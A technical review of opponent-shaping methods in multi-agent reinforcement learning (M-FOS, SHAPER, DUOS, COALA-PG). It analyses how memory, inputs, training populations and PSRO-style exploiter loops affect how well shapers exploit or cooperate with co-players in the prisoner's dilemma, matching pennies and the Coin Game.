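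| M-FOS (evolution strategies) | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 0.11, −0.11 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Naive learner | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 | −0.10, 0.10 |

Memory makes the clearest difference in matching pennies. If a fixed policy favours heads, the learner eventually exploits it, so over a long lifetime a fixed policy can do no better than play unpredictably and earn zero. A shaper with memory can change its policy once the learner has adapted.

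Memory helped less consistently in the other two games. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned about 6 points more than the Good Shepherd, but M-FOS earned slightly less than the Good Shepherd despite having both kinds of memory. Khan and colleagues suspect that its more complicated architecture made good solutions harder to find. In the Coin Game, the Good Shepherd came first. Khan and colleagues explain that an agent often doesn't need to remember past actions in this game because the current board reveals them. Two players and a coin on the same square almost always mean that both went for the same coin.

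In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2, SHAPER scored −0.1 and the naive learner −2.8. The Good Shepherd scored −1.0 and the learner −1.3. The learner did worse against SHAPER than it would have under mutual defection, as it also did against M-FOS. SHAPER's scores imply that it defected while the learner cooperated in about 90% of rounds or more. The higher score with memory therefore came largely from the learner's mistakes, which a different learner may not make.

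One experiment separated the two kinds of memory by resetting SHAPER's hidden state between matches of matching pennies. With two rounds per match, the reset reduced its score from 0.5 to 0. With 100 rounds per match, both versions scored 0.5. A long match evidently gave SHAPER enough time to work out the co-player's current policy from scratch, which was all it needed against this learner. The paper's results table describes the altered version as lacking history, but according to the method section, it lacked memory across matches.

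### The claim about learning rates

Khan and colleagues write that memory across matches lets a shaper adapt to "a change of the co-player's learning rate". If this is correct, SHAPER should handle at least some held-out learners. However, their paper doesn't test a change from one positive learning rate to another. They tried four co-player learning rates, but only to pick the best configuration, so these trials don't show how a shaper trained at one rate performs at another.

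In the closest test, which used the prisoner's dilemma, the co-player's learning rate dropped to zero after two matches. This had never happened during training. SHAPER averaged −0.8 and its co-player −2.0, while an agent without memory across matches averaged −1.25 and its co-player −1.75. Once the co-player stopped learning, SHAPER moved towards mutual defection if the co-player was defecting and towards exploitation if it was cooperating. Both are sensible responses, and the other agent did not make the switch.

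This is evidence about an unseen learning rule, but it doesn't establish that SHAPER detected that the co-player had stopped learning. A shaper could defect against a defector and exploit a cooperator using only the co-player's current behaviour, as with the 70% rule in the previous section. A better test would compare SHAPER's play against a frozen co-player with its play against a learning co-player that has the same policy.

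The paper is also unclear about which agent SHAPER was compared with. The results table labels it SHAPER without context, while the text and figure identify it as the Good Shepherd. If it was the Good Shepherd, it lacked recurrent memory within matches as well as context. SHAPER's advantage over the Good Shepherd was also larger when the co-player kept learning (0.9 points) than when it stopped (0.45 points), so the advantage after the stop can't be credited to SHAPER detecting that the co-player had stopped learning.

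### A recurrent shaper as an approximate Bayesian

There is a more general reason to expect a shaper with memory to adapt to its co-player. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that training an agent with memory on many tasks from a distribution pushes it towards Bayesian inference about which task it faces. Applied to shaping, the tasks are co-players and the distribution is the training population $\rho$. If $h_k$ is everything the shaper has observed in the first $k$ matches and $b_j$ is the co-player's behaviour in match $j$, the probability that the shaper is facing co-player $c$ is

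$$P(c\mid h_k)\;\propto\;\rho(c)\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(b_j\mid c,\,h_{j-1})$$

An ideal shaper would play to maximise its expected payoff under these probabilities, including the value of what it might learn by testing the co-player. A trained network never does this calculation explicitly. Its hidden state only has to keep the information about the co-player that affects the best response.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown rewards. They picked tasks whose Bayes-optimal solution they could calculate. The trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like that solution. The two also had similar internal structures, since the researchers could translate the hidden states of one into those of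 the other and still get nearly the same outputs.

Extending this result to shapers is an inference. Unlike a bandit's options, a co-player learns from the shaper's choices. The optimum is also much harder to find in a lifetime of 100 matches than in a 20-step bandit. M-FOS's poor result on the grid suggests that training can fall well short of the optimum.

DUOS appears to distinguish between co-players. Towards the end of its lifetimes against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 16.4% of rounds, while two copies of DUOS both cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. The meta-network has the same frozen weights in each case and receives no label for the co-player, so the difference must come from experience. Its training mixture included both kinds of co-player, although this naive learner was faster than those in training. Lee and colleagues don't report a version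 without the recurrent memory, so it is not clear how much of the difference depends on that memory.

Even a perfect Bayesian shaper has no guarantee outside its training population, because if $\rho(c)$ is zero, the probability of $c$ stays at zero whatever the shaper observes. Suppose a shaper trains on equal numbers of the invented learners with step sizes of 1 and 5, then meets one with a step size of 25. After one rewarding match, the learner cooperates in 19 of 20 rounds. A learner with a step size of 5 would do this less than once in four billion matches, but one with a step size of 1 would do it even more rarely. The formula therefore gives odds of about 160,000 to 1 in favour of a step size of 5. The shaper is almost certain of a wrong answer, and if it exploits twice in a row on that basis, the learner's probability of cooperating will have fallen to 0.12 by the second match.

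A real network might do better or worse than this, because training does not determine how it responds to sequences it never encountered. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives an example from sequence prediction.

Every architecture in that 2023 paper became less accurate on sequences longer than those used in training. The paper interprets this as a sign that the networks had learned a shortcut to the results of inference rather than a general procedure. SHAPER's performance declined less when Khan and colleagues let co-players keep learning for 1,000 matches instead of the 500 used in training. Its score fell from 22.44 to 21.94 in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma and stayed at 0.14 in matching pennies. However, the learning rule was the same throughout, so this shows only that SHAPER's memory still worked over a longer lifetime.

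The Bayesian account also explains why a shaper may not use its memory. If every co-player in training has the same learning rule, the shaper does not need to identify the rule, so meta-training does not reward it for using a match to test the co-player.

### What each input costs

Reading the co-player's policy gives a shaper exact information about how the co-player would respond, even in situations that never came up. Lee and colleagues tested M-FOS with and without this access in the prisoner's dilemma. The version with access earned 3.88 per round against a naive learner with the step size used in training. A version without it, which reads its own policy and the 20 joint moves of the last match and whose memory resets after each match, earned 3.13 against the same learner. The two networks also differ in architecture, so the missing policy may not account for the whole gap.

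The drawback is that the shaper can only read policies in one format. M-FOS takes five probabilities as input, but a recurrent co-player such as SHAPER can't be reduced to five probabilities because its next move can depend on anything earlier in the lifetime. For their tournament, Lee and colleagues had to approximate recurrent agents with policies that depend only on the previous round.

Such an approximation can lose important information. Suppose a co-player cooperates for ten rounds and then defects for ten, while the shaper cooperates throughout. From its moves, we would estimate that it cooperates 90% of the time after mutual cooperation and never after it has defected. A player with those probabilities would start defecting at a random time, so a shaper that reads only the five numbers cannot anticipate that the real co-player always switches in round 11.

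Getting access to the co-player's policy is also a problem, since an independent co-player has no reason to reveal it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that reading and outputting whole policies doesn't scale to larger games, so they switched to observed play in the Coin Game. Even there, M-FOS observes the co-player's rewards as well as its own.

SHAPER and DUOS avoid these requirements by working from their own experience, but that experience can be incomplete. After a match in which both players always defect, neither shaper has seen how the co-player responds to cooperation. DUOS's smoothed estimate of the co-player's cooperation rate is exactly one half for a situation that never arose. Only the share of rounds spent in that situation distinguishes this default from the estimate for a co-player that really does cooperate half the time. To find out more, the shaper has to cooperate and risk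 getting nothing for that round.

DUOS's inputs average the co-player's behaviour over all rounds that follow the same joint move, so they would also hide the switch in round 11. The Coin Game has too many situations for this kind of summary, so Lee and colleagues designed a separate variant for it, based on which coin each player last collected.

SHAPER's inputs contain the full sequence of moves, so it could in principle learn to recognise when a co-player changes its behaviour partway through a match. But what it keeps in memory depends on what helped during meta-training. If no training co-player ever made such a change, meta-training did not reward SHAPER for tracking one.

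## Choosing the population of training co-players

Whether a shaper learns to use its memory to tell co-players apart depends on its training population. Researchers have tried populations ranging from a single learning rule to mixtures of learners, fixed strategies and other shapers.

### One learning rule, random starting policies

In the narrowest kind of population, co-players differ only in their starting policy. Lu and colleagues used this kind in their main experiments with M-FOS. Training on it teaches a shaper to steer its co-player from whatever policy the co-player starts with.

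The starting policies may also vary less than they appear to. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method called COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). In its simplest setting, the population is ten naive learners, each a recurrent network. Every network's output layer starts at zero, so all ten initially cooperate with probability one half. Their hidden weights start out different, which can affect how they change once they start learning. The shaper therefore gets some practice with learners that behave identically at first and then diverge, but none with learners that start out as cooperators or defectors.

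### Random step sizes

Varying the co-player's step size between lifetimes gives the shaper an incentive to infer how fast the co-player learns. In the second stage of DUOS's training, Lee and colleagues drew the step size from a log-uniform distribution between 1 and 10, so a step size between 1 and 2 was as likely as one between 4 and 8.

Practice against learners of many speeds might help a shaper extrapolate to faster ones, such as the one in the tournament, because the shaper can learn how the best response changes with speed. The DUOS results can't confirm this, because the second stage, which introduced the random step sizes, also added more fixed strategies and opponents created during training. Random step sizes also cover only one kind of novelty, since all these learners still follow the exact gradient of their own payoff.

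### Fixed strategies and DUOS's first mixture

In the first stage, Lee and colleagues trained DUOS on a mixture of four co-players with these weights:

| Co-player | Weight | What pays best in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of DUOS | 40% | Mutual cooperation |
| Naive learner with a step size of 3 | 40% | Making it cooperative, then exploiting it |
| Near-constant cooperator | 10% | Defecting, for about 5 points per round |
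| Near-constant defector | 10% | Defecting, for about 1 point per round |

The two near-constant players have log-odds of 8 and −8 in every situation, so they make their usual move more than 99.9% of the time. Training against them teaches the shaper that some co-players don't respond to incentives, and that trying to steer them loses points. They also make co-players harder to recognise, because a copy of DUOS that has settled into cooperation looks just like a near-constant cooperator until somebody defects. The best responses to the two are opposite, but the shaper can tell them apart only by defecting and watching what happens next.

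In the 40% of training that is self-play, each DUOS agent receives the average of the two agents' payoffs instead of its own payoff. Two cooperators earn 6 points between them, more than any other pair of moves, so training rewards mutual cooperation directly. Averaging makes sense if the same rule will control both players, because each copy then expects the same payoff. But with this reward, the near-perfect cooperation between copies of DUOS is not evidence that shapers with separate interests would learn to cooperate.

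### From naive learners to self-play

M-FOS agents have separate interests when they train together, and this makes training unstable. Each learns independently in the meta-game, where the outcome depends heavily on how the two agents are initialised. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by gradually replacing naive co-players with M-FOS agents. An M-FOS agent faces a naive learner with probability $\lambda$ and another M-FOS agent otherwise, and $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0 during training.

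The idea comes from a game theory procedure in which all players start from a shared guess about how the others will behave, then adjust to each other. Here, they all start from a good response to a naive learner.

Lu and colleagues' paper describes the schedule only in general terms, but Lee and colleagues took the numbers from the code. In the prisoner's dilemma, $\lambda$ falls by 0.0015 per update and reaches 0 at update 667 of 1,024. In the Coin Game, it falls by 0.005 per update and reaches 0 at update 200 of 1,000. Once $\lambda$ reaches 0, training is pure self-play.

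In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01 against each other, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation. Lee and colleagues reproduced this, with an average of 2.988 out of 3 on their payoff scale. But in the Coin Game, only one of three runs with the original code passed their check.

The training population also had a large effect on their self-play scores, which they scaled so that 0 is the lowest score in the tournament and 1 is DUOS's score. An M-FOS agent that had trained only against naive learners scored 0.005 against a copy of itself. With the schedule, M-FOS scored 1.028. However, the 1.028 comes from pairs of agents that had trained together, so it doesn't show that they would cooperate with an M-FOS agent from another training run.

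The schedule is weak for transfer because it replaces the population instead of broadening it. For the last third of training in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS is not rewarded for retaining its ability to handle a naive learner. Lee and colleagues tested this version only in self-play, so how much it forgets is unknown.

### Keeping naive learners and shapers in one pool

In their second setting, Meulemans and colleagues train four shapers at the same time and keep both kinds of co-player throughout training. For each lifetime of 20 ten-round matches, a shaper plays a naive learner with probability 0.75 and one of the other shapers otherwise, and it isn't told which kind it faces. The payoffs are those of Lu and colleagues with 2 added to each, so mutual cooperation gives 1 point per round and mutual defection gives 0.

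Meulemans and colleagues argue that this mixture turns extortion into cooperation. They developed the argument in a version of the game where each policy is five numbers and gradients are exact. Shapers that trained only against naive learners became extortioners, even if they started as defectors. Across 64 runs, their final policies were much closer to Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies than random policies were.

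When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Against an extortioner, a co-player can gain only if the two players' total payoff rises, and in this game the total in each round equals the number of players who cooperate. Each extortioner therefore gives the other an incentive to cooperate more, and as both do so, their policies stop being extortionate.

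In the mixed pool, both pressures act at once. Meulemans and colleagues found that if all the shapers always defect, the training gradient raises only one of a shaper's five cooperation probabilities, that of cooperating after the shaper has defected and the co-player has cooperated. Raising it rewards naive learners for trying cooperation. It doesn't reduce the shaper's reward against other shapers, because two constant defectors never reach this situation. Mutual defection is therefore not an equilibrium in the mixed pool. Shapers that started with about a 1% chance of cooperating first learned to shape the naive learners, and only later to cooperate with each other. Without naive learners in the pool, shapers stayed at mutual defection.

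LOLA provides a further test of the argument. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperate if each looks a few of the other's learning steps ahead, but not 20. A new naive learner that trained against one of the longer-horizon agents ended up cooperating on unfair terms, which shows that these agents were trying to extort each other and had not become constant defectors. Their scores improved when Meulemans and colleagues added the ordinary gradient against the other agent's current policy, which supplies the pressure that was missing according to the argument.

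### Why the pool is not enough

In experiments with five seeds, using recurrent networks and sampled play, shapers trained by COALA-PG again extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks in the same pool with the M-FOS update, which they had reconstructed from Lu and colleagues' code, the result was mutual defection.

The two updates differ in how they weigh present against future rewards. A naive learner here plays $B=16$ games in parallel and learns from their average. One action by the shaper therefore has only about $1/B$ of the influence on the learner's next policy, but that policy then applies in all $B$ games. For an action in game $b$, COALA-PG gives credit for

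$$\frac{1}{B}R^{b}_{\text{now}}+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}R^{b'}_{\text{later}}$$

where $R^{b}_{\text{now}}$ is the shaper's reward in the rest of the current match and $R^{b'}_{\text{later}}$ is its reward in later matches of game $b'$. The M-FOS update leaves out the first $1/B$, so the current match counts 16 times as much as it should. A suitable population is of little use if the training signal hides the long-term benefit of shaping.

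Meulemans and colleagues also trained a COALA-PG shaper together with one that used the M-FOS update, while both continued to train against naive learners. Against each other, they averaged 0.850 and 0.853 points per round, close to the 1 point for full cooperation. They had trained together, so neither was a held-out learner for the other. Meulemans and colleagues expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA, but did not test this because they considered the training set-up unfair to LOLA.

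The mixed pool also worked in CleanUp-lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. Naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so each one started as a copy of a current shaper. Shapers trained by COALA-PG shared the cleaning more fairly and froze each other with a beam less often than those trained by other model-free methods.

Lee and colleagues later tried to reproduce the prisoner's dilemma results without any released code to check against. Their reconstruction passed when it trained only against naive learners, scoring 1.376 and 1.401 in two runs where the pass mark was 0.40, and it learned faster than the original. It failed in the mixed pool, scoring 0.035 on a recovery measure with a pass mark of 0.5. It failed again when they used the original paper's number of optimiser steps.

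This could be because the reconstruction is missing a detail, or because the original result depends on settings that are hard to get right. Either way, the claim that a mixed pool leads recurrent shapers to cooperate is less well supported than the claim that COALA-PG can exploit naive learners. The version of COALA-PG in Lee and colleagues' tournament trained only against naive learners, so its score there is not evidence about the mixed pool.

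### Replacing naive learners with fixed strategies

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) whether the pool needs naive learners. They trained agents that play half their matches against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy is the usual set of five cooperation probabilities, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Three of the paper's seven authors also worked on COALA-PG, so the paper extends that work but is not an independent check on it.

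Unlike in the meta-game, a lifetime here is one match of 100 rounds, and no co-player updates its policy between matches. An agent can still change its behaviour during the match, because its recurrent network responds to everything that has happened so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. It replaces the naive learner's updates, and ordinary training of the network's weights replaces meta-training.

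Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One is A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next actions, observations and rewards, starting with 200,000 matches between random fixed strategies. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its choices towards actions with better predicted results.

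With the mixed pool, both methods led to cooperation between the learning agents, in experiments with 10 seeds. Weis and colleagues then made two changes separately:

- They removed the fixed strategies, so that agents trained only with another learning agent. Both methods ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, they also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so that comparison changes two things at once.
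- They kept the pool but identified the co-player at the start of each match. The agent received a fixed strategy's five probabilities, or a string of zeros if it faced another learning agent. Again, both methods ended in mutual defection.

Identification has this effect because the agent no longer needs the history of the match. If it knows a fixed strategy's five probabilities, it can choose a best response from only the last joint move and the number of rounds left. Other learning agents are labelled too, so it can use a separate policy against them, such as constant defection, without doing worse against the fixed strategies.

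Without labels, the agent has to work out how to respond from the co-player's moves. If the co-player rewards cooperation, the agent starts to cooperate, whether it faces a fixed strategy or another learner. Another learner can therefore shape this response. A label reveals both what kind of co-player the agent faces and exactly how a fixed strategy plays, and the experiment doesn't show which of these makes labels harmful.

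Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism in stages. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good response during a match. The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained by the predictive method played each other, they moved towards cooperation.

With A2C, the exploiter earned about 1.25 points per round from the frozen agent, compared with about 0.9 for the predictive method, but it did so through an irregular pattern of play that Weis and colleagues describe as a complex adversarial strategy. Such a specific strategy may not work against another learner. In the last stage, some pairs of A2C agents moved towards cooperation and then returned to defection, depending on the seed.

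### Can fixed strategies stand in for learning rules?

A naive learner plays a fixed strategy between updates, so a shaper that has practised against many fixed strategies should be able to recognise how the learner is playing in the current match. But it has not practised influencing the next match. If every co-player in the population is fixed, then $\phi_{k+1}=\phi_k$ whatever the shaper does, so meta-training never rewards it for giving up points now to make the co-player more cooperative later.

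The invented learner with a step size of 5 shows how many points a shaper can lose this way. Suppose the learner currently cooperates 80% of the time whatever the shaper does. Against a fixed strategy like this, the best response is to defect in every match, which earns 4.2 points per round. But if the shaper always defects against the learner, the learner's cooperation falls to 60% in the second match, 35% in the third and eventually the minimum of 5%. The shaper then averages only about 1.33 points per round over 50 matches. If it alternated between exploiting and rewarding the learner, the learner would cooperate 80% of the time in every exploiting match. The shaper would average 2.1 points per round even if it earned nothing in the rewarding matches.

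Fixed strategies were enough for Weis and colleagues because each agent played the other half of its matches against learners. Playing against fixed strategies trained the agents to adapt during a match, and they then learned to shape each other's adaptation. The pool contained many fixed strategies but only one training method at a time, and all its learners adapted within a match. Weis and colleagues did not test the agents on any held-out learners, including naive learners that update between matches. Diverse fixed strategies can therefore help create learners that other agents can shape, but there is no evidence yet that they can replace a variety of learning rules.

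They can also make an agent easier to exploit. The frozen agent lost out because it had learned to respond well to whichever co-players it met. A shaper that adapts readily to unfamiliar co-players is open to the same kind of exploitation by another shaper.

### What a broad population costs

A shaper that trains on many co-players can't do better against one of them than an ideal specialist. There is a limit to how much it should give up, though. Let $J_c(\omega)$ be the average payoff against co-player $c$ of a shaper with parameters $\omega$. Let $\omega_c$ be the best parameters for that co-player alone, and $\omega^*$ the best for the whole population. Since $\omega^*$ does at least as well as $\omega_c$ on the whole population,

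$$\rho(c)\,[J_c(\omega_c)-J_c(\omega^*)]\;\le\;\sum_{c'\ne c}\rho(c')\,[J_{c'}(\omega^*)-J_{c'}(\omega_c)]$$

The left side is the broad shaper's loss against $c$, weighted by how often it meets $c$. The right side is its gain against all other co-players. If 40% of the population are naive learners, losing 1 point per round against them is worthwhile only if the shaper gains an average of at least 0.67 points per round against the other 60%.

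Some of the loss comes from the time the shaper takes to recognise a co-player. If this takes five matches, and the shaper earns 1 point per round less than a specialist during them, it loses an average of 0.1 points per round over a 50-match lifetime and 0.25 over a 20-match lifetime. A real shaper may lose more, because training on a mixture of co-players can be harder.

Lee and colleagues' tournament allows a rough comparison. These are the average payoffs that three shapers earned from the naive learner, per round in the first two games and per step in the Coin Game:

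| Shaper | Training co-players | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Mixture | 3.96 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
| M-FOS | Naive learners | 3.88 | 0.47 | 0.411 |
| SHAPER | Naive learners | 3.53 | 0.13 | 0.534 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, training against a broad population did not visibly reduce DUOS's score. It earned slightly more than M-FOS against a learner that M-FOS had trained against but DUOS had not. In matching pennies, M-FOS won more than twice as much as DUOS, so its narrow training population did not stop it from exploiting a learner that learned ten times as fast as its training partners. DUOS also did worse than both specialists in the Coin Game, but there it had not learned to shape anyone. The three shapers also differ in their inputs, architecture and amount of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the population.

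Self-play allows a cleaner comparison. Lee and colleagues trained another version of DUOS only against copies of itself, with the same design and number of training steps. In the prisoner's dilemma it scored 1.019 on their self-play scale, compared with 1 for the version trained on the mixture, a difference of less than 0.04 points per round. In the Coin Game it earned 0.075 points per step, compared with about 0.014 for the mixture version, but it had also played more lifetimes against copies of itself because it had no other co-players. Lee and colleagues designed this experiment after seeing the original self-play scores and call it exploratory. They don't report how the self-play version does against naive learners, so the experiment shows how much training on the mixture lowered self-play scores but not how much it helped against other co-players.

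## Generating harder co-players during training

In the populations described so far, researchers chose the kinds of co-player before training. A shaper can do well against all of them and still have a weakness that none of them exposes. Researchers can look for such weaknesses by training a new opponent to exploit the current shaper. They then add that opponent to the population and continue training the shaper.

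### The PSRO loop

The best-known method of this kind is Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced. The paper was a response to a problem that also affects shapers: agents that learn alongside each other can overfit to each other's policies and then generalise poorly. PSRO extends an older algorithm called double oracle, which dates from 2003. Applied to a shaper, the loop runs like this:

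1. Freeze the current agent.
2. Train an exploiter, an opponent that earns as much as it can against the frozen agent.
3. Play every saved version of the agent against every saved exploiter, and record the average payoffs in a table.
4. Use the table to compute a mixture of exploiters, meaning a probability for each one.
5. Resume training the agent against exploiters drawn from the mixture, save the result and return to step 1.

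Let $U_{ij}$ be the payoff of saved agent $i$ against exploiter $j$, and $\mu_j$ the probability of drawing exploiter $j$. Lee and colleagues, who used this loop to train DUOS, choose the mixture that holds the best of the saved agents to the lowest possible payoff:

$$\mu^*=\arg\min_{\mu}\;\max_i\;\sum_j U_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

The mixture stops the agent from cycling between old strategies. Suppose the original agent averages 1 point per round against exploiter 1, which trained against it, and 2 points against exploiter 2. Its successor averages 2 points against exploiter 1 but only 1.5 against exploiter 2. If the next round of training used only exploiter 2, the agent could improve from 1.5 to 2 by returning to its original behaviour, but it would then average only 1 point against exploiter 1 again. If exploiter 1 appears a third of the time and exploiter 2 the rest, the original agent and its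 successor both average 1.67, so the agent has to find a new strategy to improve.

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that PSRO with equilibrium mixtures eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium if the game is finite and step 2 can always find a better response when one exists. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. In practice, PSRO can rarely run for enough rounds to reach an equilibrium in large games.

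*A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's guarantees don't hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Reaching an equilibrium may also not be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection by both players is an equilibrium, so a loop could converge to it and leave both players with 1 point each.

### Six rounds of exploiters for DUOS

After 800 training steps on DUOS's first mixture of co-players, Lee and colleagues ran six rounds of the loop, with 200 more steps in each.

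Each round's exploiter is a new, small neural network. Before every match, it takes as input DUOS's current policy, its own previous policy and how much of the lifetime has passed, then outputs its policy for that match. It receives DUOS's policy after DUOS has updated it, so DUOS can't gain from the exploiter responding to an outdated policy. Evolution strategies adjust the exploiter's weights to maximise its own payoff over a lifetime. This takes at least 307,200 lifetimes per exploiter, three times as many as DUOS plays in a round. The weights then stay fixed, so the exploiter reacts to DUOS but does not learn during a lifetime.

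After computing the mixture of exploiters, Lee and colleagues resumed training with this population:

- **30% self-play.** Each copy of DUOS still receives the average of the two payoffs.
- **25% naive learners.** Their step sizes range from 1 to 10.
- **30% exploiters.** The training program draws them from the computed mixture.
- **15% fixed strategies.** These are tit-for-tat, a version of it that forgives a third of defections, a strategy that repeats its last move after an above-average payoff, constant cooperation, constant defection, and a player that keeps a random policy for one to ten matches before it starts learning naively.

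The last of these players starts learning partway through a lifetime, so it isn't really fixed. It is the only co-player in training that makes this switch, and it has only 2.5% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues deploy the rule from the final round rather than the mixture of saved agents that PSRO's equilibrium guarantee would require, so evidence that the exploiter stage helps has to come from measurements.

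### Results before and after

To measure exploitability, Lee and colleagues trained a fresh exploiter for twice as long as the exploiters used in training. From its payoff, they subtracted what a reference strategy earns against the same version of DUOS. The reference is tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and the equilibrium player in matching pennies. This table compares DUOS before and after the exploiter stage, with five training seeds per game. Margins are DUOS's payoff minus its opponent's, per round.

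| Measure | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | | | |
| Exploitability | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.232 (−0.292 to −0.171) |
| Margin against M-FOS | −0.020 | 0.124 | 0.144 (0.057 to 0.231) |
| Margin against M-FOS without access to policies | −0.199 | 0.026 | 0.225 (0.145 to 0.305) |
| Margin against SHAPER | −0.092 | 0.019 | 0.111 (0.065 to 0.158) |
| Tournament score | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.043 (0.022 to 0.065) |
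| **Prisoner's dilemma** | | | |
| Exploitability | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.029 (−0.114 to 0.057) |
| Tournament score | 2.162 | 2.182 | 0.020 (−0.151 to 0.191) |

In matching pennies, exploitability fell by more than half, and it fell in all ten runs (each seed has a separate rule for each side of the game). DUOS went from beating three of the six opponents to beating all six. The three new wins were against SHAPER and the two versions of M-FOS, none of which had appeared in training.

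Some of these wins are narrow. DUOS beat SHAPER by 0.019 points per round, and it beat M-FOS without access to policies on only three of the five seeds. The improvements are more convincing than the win count, because DUOS's margin against each of the three shapers rose on every seed.

Nearly all of the higher tournament score came from these three opponents. In a zero-sum game the margin is twice the payoff, so the three changes add 0.24 points to DUOS's combined payoff, which rose by about 0.26 against all six opponents. The other three opponents, which include the naive learner, made little difference in total. The exploiter stage taught DUOS to defend itself against unfamiliar shapers, but there is no sign that DUOS became better at shaping unfamiliar learners.

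This version of M-FOS was absent from training but still somewhat familiar because, like the exploiters, it reads both players' policies and outputs a complete new one for each match. The gains against SHAPER and the other version of M-FOS are better evidence of transfer, because neither of those reads DUOS's policy.

DUOS also remains exploitable. It scores 0.144 on this measure, whereas a player that picks heads with probability 0.5 in every round would score zero. Part of DUOS's score is unavoidable because it starts each lifetime with a random policy. But that first policy has only about 4% of the weight, and no player can win more than 1 point per round, so it accounts for at most about 0.04 of the score.

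The true exploitability could be higher because, as Bighashdel and colleagues note, an exploiter that falls short of the best response gives only a lower bound. The choice of exploiter can also change which agent looks less exploitable. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), two of the trained agents were less exploitable than an earlier supervised agent when tested with exploiters that used only a few samples, but the comparison was less clear with the strongest exploiters available. DUOS's exploitability scores come from exploiters similar to its training opponents, so an exploiter with a different design might reveal other weaknesses.

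### Why the prisoner's dilemma may be different

The results don't rule out an effect of the exploiter stage in the prisoner's dilemma. The interval for exploitability is wide enough to include both eliminating the measured 0.106 and increasing it by about half. There was also less room for improvement than in matching pennies.

Lee and colleagues also tested the prisoner's dilemma rule in Chicken and Stag Hunt without retraining it. They compared scores after 10 and 50 matches in each of the three mixed-motive games, for six comparisons in total. Only Stag Hunt after 10 matches showed a detectable change, a gain of 0.136 points per round (interval 0.060 to 0.213). One detectable gain in six comparisons is weak evidence of a general benefit.

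There are also reasons to expect the loop to work less well in these games. In matching pennies, when DUOS learns to earn more against an exploiter, the exploiter necessarily earns less.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the exploiter may become an extortioner, which takes the larger share of the gains from cooperation. Training then rewards DUOS for cooperating, because DUOS earns more that way than by refusing. If DUOS refused to cooperate, the next exploiter might have to leave it a larger share, but meta-training does not reward DUOS for this because the exploiters' weights are frozen while DUOS trains.

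In Chicken, the version of DUOS that earned more was also much more exploitable. Lee and colleagues trained another version of DUOS on Chicken, using the training recipe from the prisoner's dilemma. This version learned to swerve when its opponent kept going straight, and it earned 0.979 per round against M-FOS. The version trained on the prisoner's dilemma mostly crashed and earned 0.108, but its exploitability was 0.020, compared with 0.885 for the version that swerved. Swerving is the better response to an opponent that won't change, but it also makes going straight profitable for the opponent.

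Another difficulty is that each exploiter trains to maximise its own payoff, but the computed mixture favours exploiters that leave DUOS with little. The two objectives are equivalent in matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an exploiter can also hold DUOS's payoff down by defecting until both players get 1. Practising against such an opponent won't teach DUOS to resist extortion.

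Finally, self-play has no effect on training in matching pennies, because the average payoff of two DUOS copies is always zero. Exploiters therefore make up about 43% of the co-players that DUOS can learn from, compared with 30% in the prisoner's dilemma, where self-play pushes DUOS towards cooperation.

### What else changed during the exploiter stage

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploiters, because the same stage also introduced the range of step sizes and the new fixed strategies and raised total training steps from 800 to 2,000.

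The faster learners, the longer training and the exploiters could each have made DUOS harder to exploit in matching pennies. A naive learner with a step size of 10 exploits a predictable policy sooner than one with a step size of 3, so training against faster learners alone might make DUOS less predictable. Longer training might also have improved a rule that was still learning after 800 steps. DUOS improved against trained shapers in particular, which makes the exploiters a plausible cause but doesn't rule out the other two.

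A cleaner test would train the same five 800-step versions for another 1,200 steps without exploiters. It would keep the new step sizes and fixed strategies, and divide the exploiters' 30% among the other co-players in proportion to their existing shares, giving 43% self-play, 36% naive learners and 21% fixed strategies. Comparing these versions with the ones trained with exploiters would show what the exploiters added. Training the 800-step versions for 1,200 more steps on the original mixture instead would show how much of the change came from longer training alone.

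A further comparison could test whether the loop is necessary by training six exploiters against the 800-step version and keeping them for the rest of training. If this worked equally well, DUOS would need a variety of exploiters but not new ones that respond to each improvement.

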